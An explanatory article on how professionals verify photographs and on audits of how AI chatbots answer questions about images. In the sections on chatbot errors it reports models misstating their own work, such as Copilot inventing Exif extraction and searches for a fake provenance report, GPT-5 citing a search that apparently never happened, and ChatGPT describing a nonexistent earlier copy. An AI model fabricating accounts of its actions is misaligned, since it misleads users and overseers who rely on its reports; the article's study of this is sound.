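# Using photo verification methods to check what AI models say about images

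## How professionals verify a photograph, and what AI models claim about one

Photo verification means checking whether a photograph shows what its caption says. Verifiers may be fact-checkers, journalists or open-source investigators (who work from publicly available material). They look for earlier copies of a picture, read the records stored in its file, use details in the scene to work out where and when it was taken, and talk to the person who took it.

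Multimodal models, AI models that take images and text and answer in text, now make the same kinds of claims. Someone who uploads a picture can get a place, a date, an event and an opinion on whether the picture is real, but often cannot tell from the answer whether the model checked anything first. People cannot review large numbers of these answers one by one. An automated check would help, meaning a program that tests a claim about an image without a person judging each case. The verifiers' methods are the natural place to look for one.

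### One photograph, five questions

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of the media behind fact-checked false claims, reproduces a picture that circulated as "the Tower One Hotel" in Nakuru, Kenya. The building is the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore. A false description was enough to make the claim, without any editing of the picture.

A verifier starts by distrusting such a picture. GIJN's *A Guide to Verifying Digital Content in Emergencies*, an excerpt from a handbook for journalists and aid workers, recommends starting from the assumption that material from the public is inaccurate or taken out of its original context. The next step, which may need no image tools, is to check whether the event happened, as Shaydanay Urbani advises in *Verifying Online Information*, a 2019 guide from First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists. For a video of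 long queues at Chicago's O'Hare airport, a verifier would first look for reports of trouble there. For the picture of the hotel, they would first find out whether Nakuru has a Tower One Hotel.

The verifier then asks five questions. Urbani puts "Is this the original?" first because the others depend on it. A verifier who studies a repost may end up with the reposter's name, date and place. The question concerns provenance, the history of an image from its capture or creation to the copy in hand. Verifiers usually use reverse image search, which takes an image as its query and returns pages containing the same or similar images. For a building as famous as Marina Bay Sands, those pages would very probably name Singapore, and the verifier might stop there.

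To establish who captured a picture, Urbani separates the person who took it from the person who posted it. In Urbani's example, an eyewitness in Cairo sends a video to a friend in Paris, who puts it on Twitter. The eyewitness is the source that matters. Whoever wrote the Nakuru caption may never have been near the hotel.

"When?" is similarly easy to get wrong, since the timestamp on a post records when the photograph was uploaded. The camera's Exif data may include the time of capture, but almost all social platforms remove this data. Verifiers then turn to chronolocation, which means working out the time of a photograph from shadows, weather and other details that can be dated. The date may be the only thing in dispute for a picture of a flood or a riot, though it hardly matters for the hotel.

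Answering "Where?" takes geolocation, which means working out where the photographer stood from what the photograph shows. Location tags on posts can be wrong, so Urbani wants a match with a map or satellite image. Three towers under one long roof deck, for example, are easy to match.

The remaining question is "Why?", which Urbani concedes is nearly impossible to verify. The Nakuru caption could be a joke, a bid for clicks or an honest mistake, and the best a verifier can do is ask.

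### Graded answers

First Draft also published the five questions as a one-page chart for photographs. Each question has five possible answers, running from "no" to "yes" in traffic-light colours, because it is "rarely possible to be 100% confident" about every aspect of an eyewitness picture. The two ends of each scale look like this:

| Question | Weakest answer | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|
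| Is this the original? | A reverse image search finds identical photographs online from before the event | The source sent it directly, and the newsroom has spoken to them |
| Who captured it? | It came from an anonymous email address or chat number | The source answered questions, and the answers fit the Exif data, weather reports and their online footprint |
| Where? | There are no location data and no visual clues to pursue | The source named other landmarks in view, and online maps agree |
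| When? | The sender is anonymous and there are no Exif data | Exif data, combined with other checks, confirm the time |
| Why? | Nobody knows who took it, so the motive is unknown too | The photographer confirmed the circumstances |

Verification can give partial answers. Signs, architecture and clothing may identify only a broad region. A search may turn up no other versions of the photograph, and basic shadow and reflection checks may reveal no tampering.

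The answers in the bottom row are less alike than their colours suggest. Identical photographs from before the event are strong evidence against the caption, while an anonymous sender is only a gap in the evidence. A program that scored both as failures would reject many honest pictures. At the other end, four of the five strongest answers require a conversation with the source, so software that can only search and compare can't reach most of the top grades. The chart ranks evidence by the judgement of experienced trainers and gives no error rates, so a green answer doesn't correspond to a probability.

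Automated checks also need verdicts between true and false. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to give real claims one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. A system that answers "not enough evidence" is abstaining, which chiefly guards against false acceptance, or passing a false claim. A system can always lower its false acceptances by abstaining more, but every abstention hands the case back to a person or leaves it unresolved.

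A grade is also of little use if nobody can retrace how it was reached. Urbani tells verifiers to take screenshots of everything, because posts disappear. The European Broadcasting Union's *Investigative geolocation* sets out a stricter routine of saving the source page, logging the tools and coordinates, noting which visual clues decided the matter, and computing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) to show that the files have not changed since. The evidence record is the set of saved pages, matched images, dates and tool outputs that support a verdict.

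### How common miscaptioned photographs are

The hotel picture is an out-of-context, or "miscaptioned", image, meaning a real image with a false caption about its place, date, people or event. Dufour and colleagues call this context manipulation, as distinct from content manipulation, which alters or synthesises the pixels. Their subtypes include false dates, places, identities and circumstances, such as a celebration presented as a riot. Their examples include a figurine of a chickadee that circulated as the smallest bird in the world and a display of petrol prices that was in test mode. About 40% of the context manipulations fitted none of their subtypes.

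For the survey, 83 trained raters worked through 135,838 English-language fact-checks, finishing in November 2023. Context manipulation was the most common way of misusing an image at every point with enough data. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) cites the survey as showing that context manipulation made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation fact-checkers examined in 2023. Fact-checkers choose what to examine, so the share may be different in what people see. The raters also found, to the surprise of Dufour and colleagues, that most context manipulations include the false caption in the image itself, as overlaid text. A model given such an image therefore receives the false claim along with the scene.

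AI-generated images were rare in the survey until the spring of 2023 and then multiplied. More recent counts come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose network of fact-checking organisations pools its fact-checks every month. Content made or altered with AI accounted for 252 of 1,605 fact-checks (16%) in December 2025, which EDMO (2026) called a record. Jornal Económico's *Notícias falsas criadas ou manipuladas com IA continuam a aumentar* (2026) reported that the share reached 20% in January and March 2026, and EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) put it at 15% for September (235 of 1,525). British fact-checkers had a similar impression of 2025, and Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* describes a "step change in volume".

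AI content has grown, though not steadily. It is harder to say whether it has displaced the miscaptioned photograph. The EDMO percentages cover all fact-checks, including those of videos and plain text, so they cannot be compared with the 40% figure for 2023. They also don't show how many of the remaining cases involve a real picture with a false caption. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may have changed since their data ended. The two also appear together, as they did after the American military operation in Venezuela in January 2026, when EDMO (2026) recorded both AI-made and out-of-context material.

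### Four kinds of statement in a model's answer

Suppose someone uploads the hotel photograph with its Nakuru caption. A model answers that the picture shows three tall towers with a long deck across the top, and that this is the Tower One Hotel in Nakuru shortly after its opening. It adds that the image appears to be a genuine, unedited photograph and that a web search confirms the details. Each part of this answer has to be checked against different evidence.

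The towers and the deck are visible, so anyone with the picture can check them without First Draft's five questions. Models do get visible things wrong, but the remedy is to look again or have another program look.

The hotel's name, the city and the date are context claims, statements about an image that its pixels alone do not settle. The questions of who, when, where and why address these claims directly. The question about the original also helps, since an earlier copy often comes with an earlier caption. Researchers have turned some of these questions into fields for a program to fill in. COVE, a system built by Tonglet and colleagues, predicts seven items for each image. Four of them (source, date, location and motivation) match First Draft's who, when, where and why, and the other three are people, things and event. Urbani's doubts about motive presumably apply to software too, since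 it can at best report what somebody once wrote about why the picture exists.

"Genuine and unedited" is a claim about authenticity, meaning that a camera recorded the scene and nobody has altered the image since. The questions about the original and about who captured it are relevant here, as are content credentials, which are cryptographically signed records, attached to some media files, of how the file was made and edited. Even if the hotel photograph is genuine, a reader who learns only that it is "real" may well assume the caption is true too. As Dufour and colleagues point out, generated images have no earlier original for a search to find, so an empty search result is equally consistent with a new photograph and a generated image.

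The model's statement that it searched the web is about its own actions, so studying the photograph cannot test it. The advice that GIJN republished has a question that applies here, although it is not among First Draft's five. It tells verifiers to ask every witness "How do you know that?" and then "How else do you know that?" A human witness answers with more testimony, but whoever runs a model can log the searches it made and the pages it opened, and a program can compare the model's answer with that log. If the log shows no search, the statement is false even if the model named the right hotel. The EBU tells journalists to confirm every fact an AI model reports with a source other than the model, so the model's own assurance that it has checked is not enough.

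### Why a closer look does not settle a context claim

A program that examines only an image cannot tell whether its caption is true, even with a sharper image or a better model. Tonglet and colleagues assembled a test set of 624 real images, each paired with a false caption that fact-checkers had debunked and an accurate one that GPT-4 wrote from the established facts. Such a program receives the same input whichever caption is attached, so its conclusion about the pixels must be the same for both.

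Checking whether a caption fits its picture can help expose a false caption. Many programs do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent images or texts so that similar items get similar numbers. A caption about an earthquake under a photograph of a beach wedding will stand out, and the mismatch is some evidence that the caption is false. But people who want a false caption to be believed tend to choose a picture that suits it, as "Tower One Hotel, Nakuru" suits a photograph of a large modern hotel. A good fit is therefore very weak evidence that a caption is true.

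Photographs can contain many clues to place and time, and a model that recognises a famous landmark such as Marina Bay Sands can reject the Nakuru caption without a search. Capable models probably catch many such errors. But the recognition still relies on evidence from outside the photograph, in this case other pictures of the resort in the training data, and it leaves no record of that evidence for anyone to inspect. It also doesn't help when the caption gives the right street but the wrong year. EBU tells journalists to use models to read small clues quickly and to leave confirmation to maps and a person. This is a newsroom rule, not a measurement of what current models can do.

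Dufour and colleagues observe that a miscaptioned picture typically has no trace of tampering. It is exposed by a conflict between the claims that different people have attached to the same image, together with the order in which those claims appeared. Fact-checkers' habits fit this account. In the 352 claims that Cao and colleagues used as their test set, fact-checkers relied on written evidence for 84.7% and on reverse image search for 67.3%, with many claims needing both. They analysed the image itself for 21.3%.

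## What AI models get wrong when asked about photographs

Many people already ask AI models to verify claims. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of such requests on social media, cites a count of 1,555,275 requests in English to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On X, a user tags Grok beneath a post, asks whether the post is true, and usually gets a public answer within seconds. The count covers claims of every kind. The evidence on photographs comes from much smaller audits, which are better at showing how models go wrong than how often.

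### The Tow Center test

In August 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The testers gave each chatbot ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who it came from. A fact-checker could have found all of this fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search. An answer passed only if it had the right place, date and photographer. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, the Columbia Journalism Review's account of the test, reports that 14 of the 280 answers passed.

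The seven chatbots passed 14 times in total, a rate of 5%, and the passes were very unevenly spread. GPT-5 passed just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot answered 40 of the queries, GPT-5 had about 11 of the passes and the other six had about three combined.

The pass mark was strict. The models did better on place than on date, and better on date than on the photographer's name, so someone who only wanted to know which country a flood was in would have got a correct answer more than 5% of the time. But the pictures were also easy to trace, because reputable outlets had published all of them, often with a credit, and an ordinary reverse image search would have found those pages. The results are therefore little guide to how the models would do with a picture that has just appeared on social media and has not been published elsewhere. CJR thinks the models may be more useful there,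 because they read small clues well. Most of them made out the blurred signs in a photograph of a "No Kings Day" protest in Los Angeles and used them to find the exact spot.

### How the wrong answers came about

A reverse image search engine computes a digital fingerprint from an image's colours, shapes and textures and looks for other images that match it. Most of the chatbots seem instead to have described the picture in words, searched for those words, and refined the search as results came in. This can work. Given an Associated Press photograph of the October 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity picked out a Spanish-style number plate, stucco buildings and muddy brown water. It searched for floods that fitted, and then for photographers who had covered them. This was the only one of the ten pictures for which it got everything right.

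The method fails when many photographs fit the same words. One test picture showed a house in Azgour, Morocco, after the September 2023 earthquake. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high placed it in Ukraine during the early weeks of the Russian invasion. A similar photograph shows a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, and "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. Anyone who compared the two pictures would see that they show different rooms. The description leaves out the details that tell them apart, so a more thorough search for the same words would not have helped.

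Grok got the Valencia photograph wrong for a different reason. It identified much the same clues as Perplexity, but was misled by a person's shirt that read "Venice Beach". Grok narrowed the search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, ruled out California because the other clues were European, and answered that the picture showed floods in Venice. A fact-checker would be unlikely to treat the shirt as evidence of where the picture was taken. Once a model had the wrong place, it often went on to find a date and a photographer to match.

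When shown a photograph of Pope Leo XIV taken in the Vatican in May 2025, most of the tools recognised the place but named the wrong pope, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI. They then got the date and photographer wrong too. CJR suggests that the models may have given the more likely answer because far more pictures of the earlier popes exist.

A later experiment makes this explanation more plausible. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on famous pictures edited so that only knowledge of the original scene could expose the change. In 132 of the pictures, a synthetic face replaced a public figure's. When asked only whether the picture was authentic, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model in the test, named the missing person in 74.2% of its answers. In 32.6% of all its answers, it both named the person and judged the picture authentic. Failure to detect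 the changed face explains only part of this. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could tell the new face from the old one in 55 of 119 cases when shown only the faces, yet it accepted 63.6% of those 55 pictures as authentic when shown the whole pictures.

Bao and colleagues also edited famous scenes by adding people at the edges who could not have been there. Telling the models the true event and date did not help them explain what was wrong. The same information did help when the picture was first cropped to make the scene less familiar. This was true for all 21 of the models that usually recognised the scenes and caught a reasonable share of the edits. The Pope Leo case differs somewhat because that photograph was new and unedited, but in both cases what the model had learned in training seems to have outweighed the face in the picture.

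The remaining error is the most troubling for anyone overseeing these answers, because the evidence is false as well as the conclusion. Asked about a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot produced a full provenance report. According to the report, Copilot had extracted Exif data from the file, but the file was a screenshot and had none. The report also listed searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, a shadow analysis with a tool from the investigative group Bellingcat, and a search of US Copyright Office records. These steps supposedly confirmed that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. They are the steps a careful verifier would take, so a reader who knows something about verification might well find the report more convincing than a bare guess.

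Switching on "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking" modes did not fix any of these problems. The models answered more often, but not necessarily more correctly. Bellingcat found something similar when it tested models only on identifying locations. According to GIJN, the expensive GPT-5 Pro did no better than o4-mini-high on five hard pictures.

### Real pictures called fake, and fakes called real

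All ten photographs in the Tow Center test were genuine, but each of the seven models called at least one AI-generated. The worst, o4-mini-high, did so for six. The reason given was often that no news outlet had published the picture. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that "a thorough reverse search" had not found it at Reuters or any other agency. The search either missed the picture or never took place, and finding nothing would not have been evidence that the picture was fake. Some verdicts also changed with the file format, so a model might call a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or vice versa.

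A wrong caption can also lead a model to call a real photograph fake. When Bao and colleagues showed models untouched historical photographs with a sentence naming a different event from the same era, GPT-5.6 called 83.9% of them fake and Gemini 3.8 Flash called 80.6% fake. These pairs are simple examples of out-of-context images. The models correctly flagged a problem but placed it in the photograph instead of the caption. The scoring may exaggerate the problem because it sorted every verdict into real or fake, with no category for a real picture with a wrong caption. But people who ask a chatbot "is this real?" present it with the same two options.

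The opposite error, accepting a fake, drew more public attention. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, describes a picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Co's whereabouts were unknown at the time, and people trying to find him asked Google's AI Mode whether the picture was real. It said yes. AFP's fact-checkers traced the picture, which by then had more than a million views, to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. AFP also found a fake image of men marching with torches during protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Someone had made it with Gemini, but both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as a genuine picture of the protest.

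A company's chatbot cannot recognise the output of the company's own image generator because it has no general record of the pictures the generator has made for other people. It can only judge how an image looks, and the generator is designed to make images that look real. To get round this, Google puts a hidden mark called SynthID into the pixels of images made with its tools, and a separate detector can look for it.

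In *AI Fools Itself* (2026), Chomnalez and Marchl of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots could recognize AI-generated images and videos. In January 2026, Gemini correctly identified five out of five images from Google's Nano Banana Pro, even after the testers had removed the visible watermark. The testers also removed the visible logo from 20 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's generator, and asked each chatbot two questions about each video. Counting refusals to answer as failures, Gemini failed 31 times out of 40, ChatGPT 37 times and Grok 38 times. OpenAI told Chomnalez and Marchl that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT mentioned this limitation in 2.5% of the tests.

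The companies have since added watermarks to more images and given the public access to detectors. In May, OpenAI announced that its images would also carry SynthID and introduced a public verification tool (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). In July it gave developers access, so programs can now run the check. In October, Google launched a public site that covers its own tools and those of industry partners (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). Someone with the picture of Elizaldy Co could now check it there. But these detectors can't identify images from generators that leave no mark, and a positive result can also mislead. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) concerns a real photograph of an American congressman watching football with his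 father. It carried an AI watermark because someone had altered parts of it to protect the family's privacy. The watermark showed that an AI tool had edited the file, but it didn't show that the scene was invented.

### Before and after a fact-check appears

The Tow Center chose photographs whose history was already public. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a harder test by first asking models about claims that were still spreading, before it had published its own findings. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok, then asked again after the article came out. In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One error in this count can involve several models.

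Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concern pictures or videos. In 14 of these, a model accepted a fabricated or edited image or video as genuine, such as an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight. In two, a model mistook fiction (a video game and an Egyptian television series) for news footage. Ten involve real material attributed to the wrong place, date or event. For example, Grok said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT placed the same video on a named street in Tel Aviv and attributed it to a named Israeli broadcaster. In the last, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the error made with the miscaptioned photograph, declaring real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates to be AI-generated. Miscaptioning therefore accounted for a substantial share of the errors, even in a year when AI fakes got most of the attention.

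Models often corrected themselves after a fact-check was published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture did so, and others cited Full Fact's work when they changed their answers. But two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, was genuine. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor of New York. The corrections help readers, but they are weak evidence that a model can verify anything, because a chatbot that repeats a fact-check is relying on verification done by a person.

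Google objected that Full Fact had used older models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest. The first point is fair, but the retest is less persuasive because Full Fact's articles were online by then for Gemini to find. OpenAI made a more important objection, that the prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. ChatGPT may therefore never have opened the AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan that it identified as "the East Lancs car boot sale". If so, the error is weak evidence of how well it reads images, though an ordinary user who pastes in a link would receive the same confident answer. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

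Models look much better in a test of text. In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published that August, found that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, all six replied that the premise was faulty (Russia had shelled it). Mike Caulfield, a researcher on digital literacy who had warned CJR about chatbots a year earlier, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class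 did as well with an ordinary search engine.

The 5% and 75% results are hard to compare because the two tests differed in almost every way. NPR's test came a year later, used newer models and asked yes-or-no questions, while the Tow Center's asked for three exact facts. NewsGuard had also written a fact-check of every story in NPR's test, and some of the stories had been circulating for months. NPR cites research that AI tools make more errors when reliable sources on a subject are scarce, as they usually are for a new photograph. The medium probably matters too, because a model can search for the words of a false story directly but has to describe a photograph in words first.

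Regular auditing has so far covered text questions, the easier case. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a new public benchmark, covers ten weeks of daily questions to leading chatbots. All 22 questions were in text. None of the chatbots repeated the core falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic topics, though they sometimes presented outdated facts as current.

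### What newer models do better

AI models have improved most clearly at telling real faces from generated ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits, a third of them real, from a test that 1,667 adults had already taken. At best, the models of June 2026 equalled people in their twenties, who averaged 88.5%. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% when accuracy on real and generated portraits was weighted equally. Its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, whereas many earlier models were far overconfident.

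Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait, but it also called 22.7% of the real ones AI-generated. How much this matters depends on how many of the portraits people upload are fake. If 100 of 1,000 portraits were fake, the model would, at those rates, catch all 100 but also flag about 204 real ones, so about two out of three portraits it flagged would be real. Kim and colleagues collected 3,738 of the reasons models gave, which were little help in telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. Answers that mentioned over-smooth skin were more accurate than average when the portrait was generated, and far less accurate when it was real, because models mostly mentioned it when they judged a portrait to be AI-generated, whether or not it was. The test covers only portraits, and the generated ones came from two generators as they stood in July 2025.

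*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of whether the situation in a picture has factual support, however the picture was made. It used 1,527 images and scored whether the model's verdict was right and whether the model had given sufficient grounds for it. Models answered first from the image alone, then with tools for web search, reverse image search and reading pages. The testers blocked fact-checking sites so that models couldn't look up the answer.

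| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy, with tools | Right with sufficient grounds, image only | Right with sufficient grounds, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |

The accuracy columns give equal weight to supported and refuted images, so guessing would score 50%. Tools barely changed how often the models were right, but greatly increased how often they could justify their answers. Some of that increase is to be expected, since a model without a search tool has little to cite beyond its memory. Even with every tool, GPT-5.5 gave a correct and properly grounded answer for only about half of the images. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so its own row calls for some caution.

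The models released since October 2026 are harder to assess. *MarrBench* (2026) tested several of them on classic vision tasks such as tracing glands in a tissue sample and marking defects on a circuit board. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.2 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 60.2 each. All ten models did worse on real images than on computer-drawn ones, with Gemini scoring 40.8 on real images and 73.8 on drawn ones. These results give some indication of how well the models see, but the tasks didn't involve working out where, when or by whom a photograph was taken.

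No published test of the newest models on those questions seems to resemble the Tow Center's, though these models may well do much better. Some of GPT-5's lead already came from what looked like real reverse image searches, for which it gave links to pages containing the picture. A model that did this every time would avoid the mistake with the two kitchens. Repeating the test with the same ten photographs would no longer reliably show whether models have improved, because the Tow Center has published the pictures, its prompts and the models' answers, and a chatbot with web access could find the solutions there. A fair repeat needs new photographs, including some that no news site has published.

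## Finding earlier copies with reverse image search

In May 2026 a picture of an enormous crowd circulated in Britain as a photograph of the Unite the Kingdom march on 16 May. Others said it showed a Shakira concert on Copacabana Beach in Brazil on 2 May. According to Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march*, people had been sharing the picture since at least February, which rules out both events. Full Fact didn't have to work out where the crowd was. The crowd may not be real, since the picture carries a SynthID watermark from Google's AI tools.

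To look for earlier copies of a picture, a reverse image search engine turns it into a short numerical summary, looks for similar summaries in an index of pictures from the web, and ranks the matches. A person or a program then opens the pages, works out when each copy appeared, and reads the caption beside it. The chatbots in the Tow Center test mostly skipped the numerical summary and searched using a description in words.

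### Fingerprints that survive copying

Saving a photograph and reposting it rarely produces an identical file. The platform may shrink and compress the picture, which slightly changes most of the pixel values. The hashes that the EBU recommends for evidence files can't match these copies, because they change completely if a single pixel does. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of the picture that changes only slightly when the picture does.

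*MONET* (2026) describes a common version of perceptual hashing, which was used to remove duplicates in building MONET, a collection of 103.8 million images for training image generators. The program converts each image to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. It keeps the coefficients (strengths) of the 64 broadest patterns and writes 1 for each coefficient above the median and 0 for the others. It compares two of these 64-bit fingerprints by counting the positions at which they differ, a count called the Hamming distance.

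The example below uses made-up numbers and only eight coefficients, all for patterns that run from left to right.

| Version | Coefficients | Median | Fingerprint | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52, −18, 31, 7, −25, 12, −3, 40 | 9.5 | 10100101 | 0 |
| Recompressed | 50, −17, 30, 11, −24, 10, −4, 39 | 10.5 | 10110001 | 2 |
| Mirrored | 52, 18, 31, −7, −25, −12, −3, −40 | −5 | 11100010 | 4 |

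Recompression moved two values near the median across it, so two bits flipped. Mirroring keeps the size of every coefficient but reverses the sign of every second one. Here it changed half of the bits, about as many as would differ between two unrelated pictures. This kind of search can therefore hardly detect a mirrored copy that a person would easily recognise.

A two-bit difference matters much less in a 64-bit fingerprint than in this small one. In MONET, copies at a distance of 2 were visually indistinguishable, and the program still found true copies at 4, though these differed slightly in resolution or colour. But it also found false matches at a distance of 1, because the fingerprint records only the rough layout of light and dark, and many pictures share a layout. A bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug ended up in one group because each was a small object on a plain background.

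A stricter limit on the distance removes some of these false matches but also misses some true copies. The survey *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) describes this as a general trade-off between robustness (giving altered copies similar fingerprints) and discrimination (giving different pictures different ones).

### Embeddings and look-alikes

Embeddings can catch many copies that a perceptual hash misses. To compare two of these lists of numbers, a program treats each list as an arrow in space and computes their cosine similarity. It multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0.

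MONET used SSCD, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise copies, for a second pass. SSCD represents each image as 512 numbers. For every image, the program retrieved the 64 nearest neighbours from an index and treated those with a similarity of at least 0.75 as copies. Hashing had already removed about 21.6 million images, and this pass removed another 5.2 million.

| Difference between two pictures | Perceptual hash | Copy-detection embedding |
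|---|---|---|
| Mild recompression or resizing | Usually matches | Usually matches |
| Small logo or watermark | Usually matches | Usually matches |
| Mirroring | Usually misses | Usually matches |
| Large crop | Usually misses | Usually matches |
| Change of colour or tone | Often misses | Usually matches |
| Unrelated objects in a similar layout | Sometimes matches wrongly | Usually keeps them apart |
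| Same template with different text | Varies | Often matches wrongly |

Text inside a picture has little effect on the embedding. Two bar charts with entirely different titles and data got a similarity of 0.92 because they used the same template. This can help with miscaptioned photographs, because the embedding can still match a clean copy to one with the false caption written across it. It is a problem for charts, quotations and screenshots of headlines, where the claim is in the text.

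Look-alike scenes are harder to distinguish from true copies. SSCD's developers recommend the similarity limit of 0.75 because about 90% of the pairs above it were true copies in a standard test. When MONET's makers inspected random pairs, those below the limit were merely related, such as different photographs of the same scene. COVE, Tonglet and colleagues' system, instead uses CLIP embeddings to compare the picture with images from the web, and accepts a web image's caption if the similarity exceeds a set limit. CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, so its embeddings reflect what a picture is about. Photographs of two different kitchens with collapsed ceilings, like those in Azgour and Kharkiv, could plausibly score high.

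A false match also does more harm in verification than in cleaning a dataset. MONET lost one training image for each mistake, but a program that mistakes an old photograph of a similar flood for an earlier copy will reject a true caption. It therefore makes sense to treat the engine's matches as candidates and compare each one with the original in detail before using its date.

### What a dated copy proves

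If a copy of a picture was online before an event, the picture cannot show that event. This is about as close to proof as photo verification gets. One video in Full Fact's trial of chatbots showed the Unite the Kingdom march of September 2025 but circulated as footage of the May 2026 march. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT accepted the later date. A copy from 2025 rules out that date, however similar the crowds and flags at the two marches were.

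An older copy of a photograph can disprove a caption only if the caption implies a date. The caption that placed the Marina Bay Sands in Nakuru made a claim about a place, so an older copy alone doesn't contradict it. The older copy's caption might name a different place, but being older doesn't by itself make that caption true. Matching the photograph to a map would show which caption is right.

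A copy from after the event does little to confirm a caption, because the caption could still be false if the search missed an earlier copy. First Draft's chart gives only a middling grade to a photograph that appears to be the first of many versions online if the uploader hasn't confirmed it.

The chart rates a photograph higher when a search finds no other versions, and gives it the second-best grade if basic checks of shadows and reflections also look normal. That was reasonable in 2019, but it is hard to defend now that anyone can generate a picture with no earlier copies.

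An empty result is stronger evidence that a picture isn't recycled if the search usually finds earlier copies. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) tested how often it does on 5Pils, a collection of 1,676 images from fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan. Google's engine found readable pages with full or partial matches for 66.2% of the test images that were known to have appeared before. Suppose half of the pictures in a batch are recycled and the search succeeds at this rate. An empty result then lowers the chance that a picture is recycled from 50% to about 25%, but it doesn't show whether the picture is AI-generated.

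The check also depends on the date of the copy. The search engine TinEye can sort its results by age, but TinEye's *Can I sort my results?* explains that the date shown is when its crawler first found the image, which may have been online much longer. This error is safe when refuting a caption, since the image certainly existed by the date shown. The date printed on a page, however, can be earlier than the picture on it. An article from 2019 may contain a picture that an editor added last week, or a page may show today's headlines beside an old story. A program that relied on such a date would wrongly refute a true caption.

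Google's "About this image" feature may show when Google first saw the image "or visually similar images", according to Google's *Learn more about an image*. This is a useful hint, but the date of a similar image doesn't help date this one. The feature may also list pages where the picture appeared much earlier than in the other results, and these are worth opening.

For edited pictures, the 5Pils system treated the earliest published match as the unedited original. This barely improved its answers, partly because the search results often didn't include the unedited version.

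A chatbot may also report an earlier copy that doesn't exist. ChatGPT told Full Fact that the video of the Glasgow fire matched footage from October 2024. A real copy from that date would have ruled out both the true caption and the false one. The evidence record should therefore include the page showing the matching picture, not only a description of it.

### Where automated searches fail

Published fact-checks are a poor guide to how often reverse image search fails. Many mention a search, but Dufour and colleagues found that the searches mentioned were almost always reported as successful. Fact-checkers presumably leave out many searches that find nothing useful, while researchers who automate the search have to count those failures.

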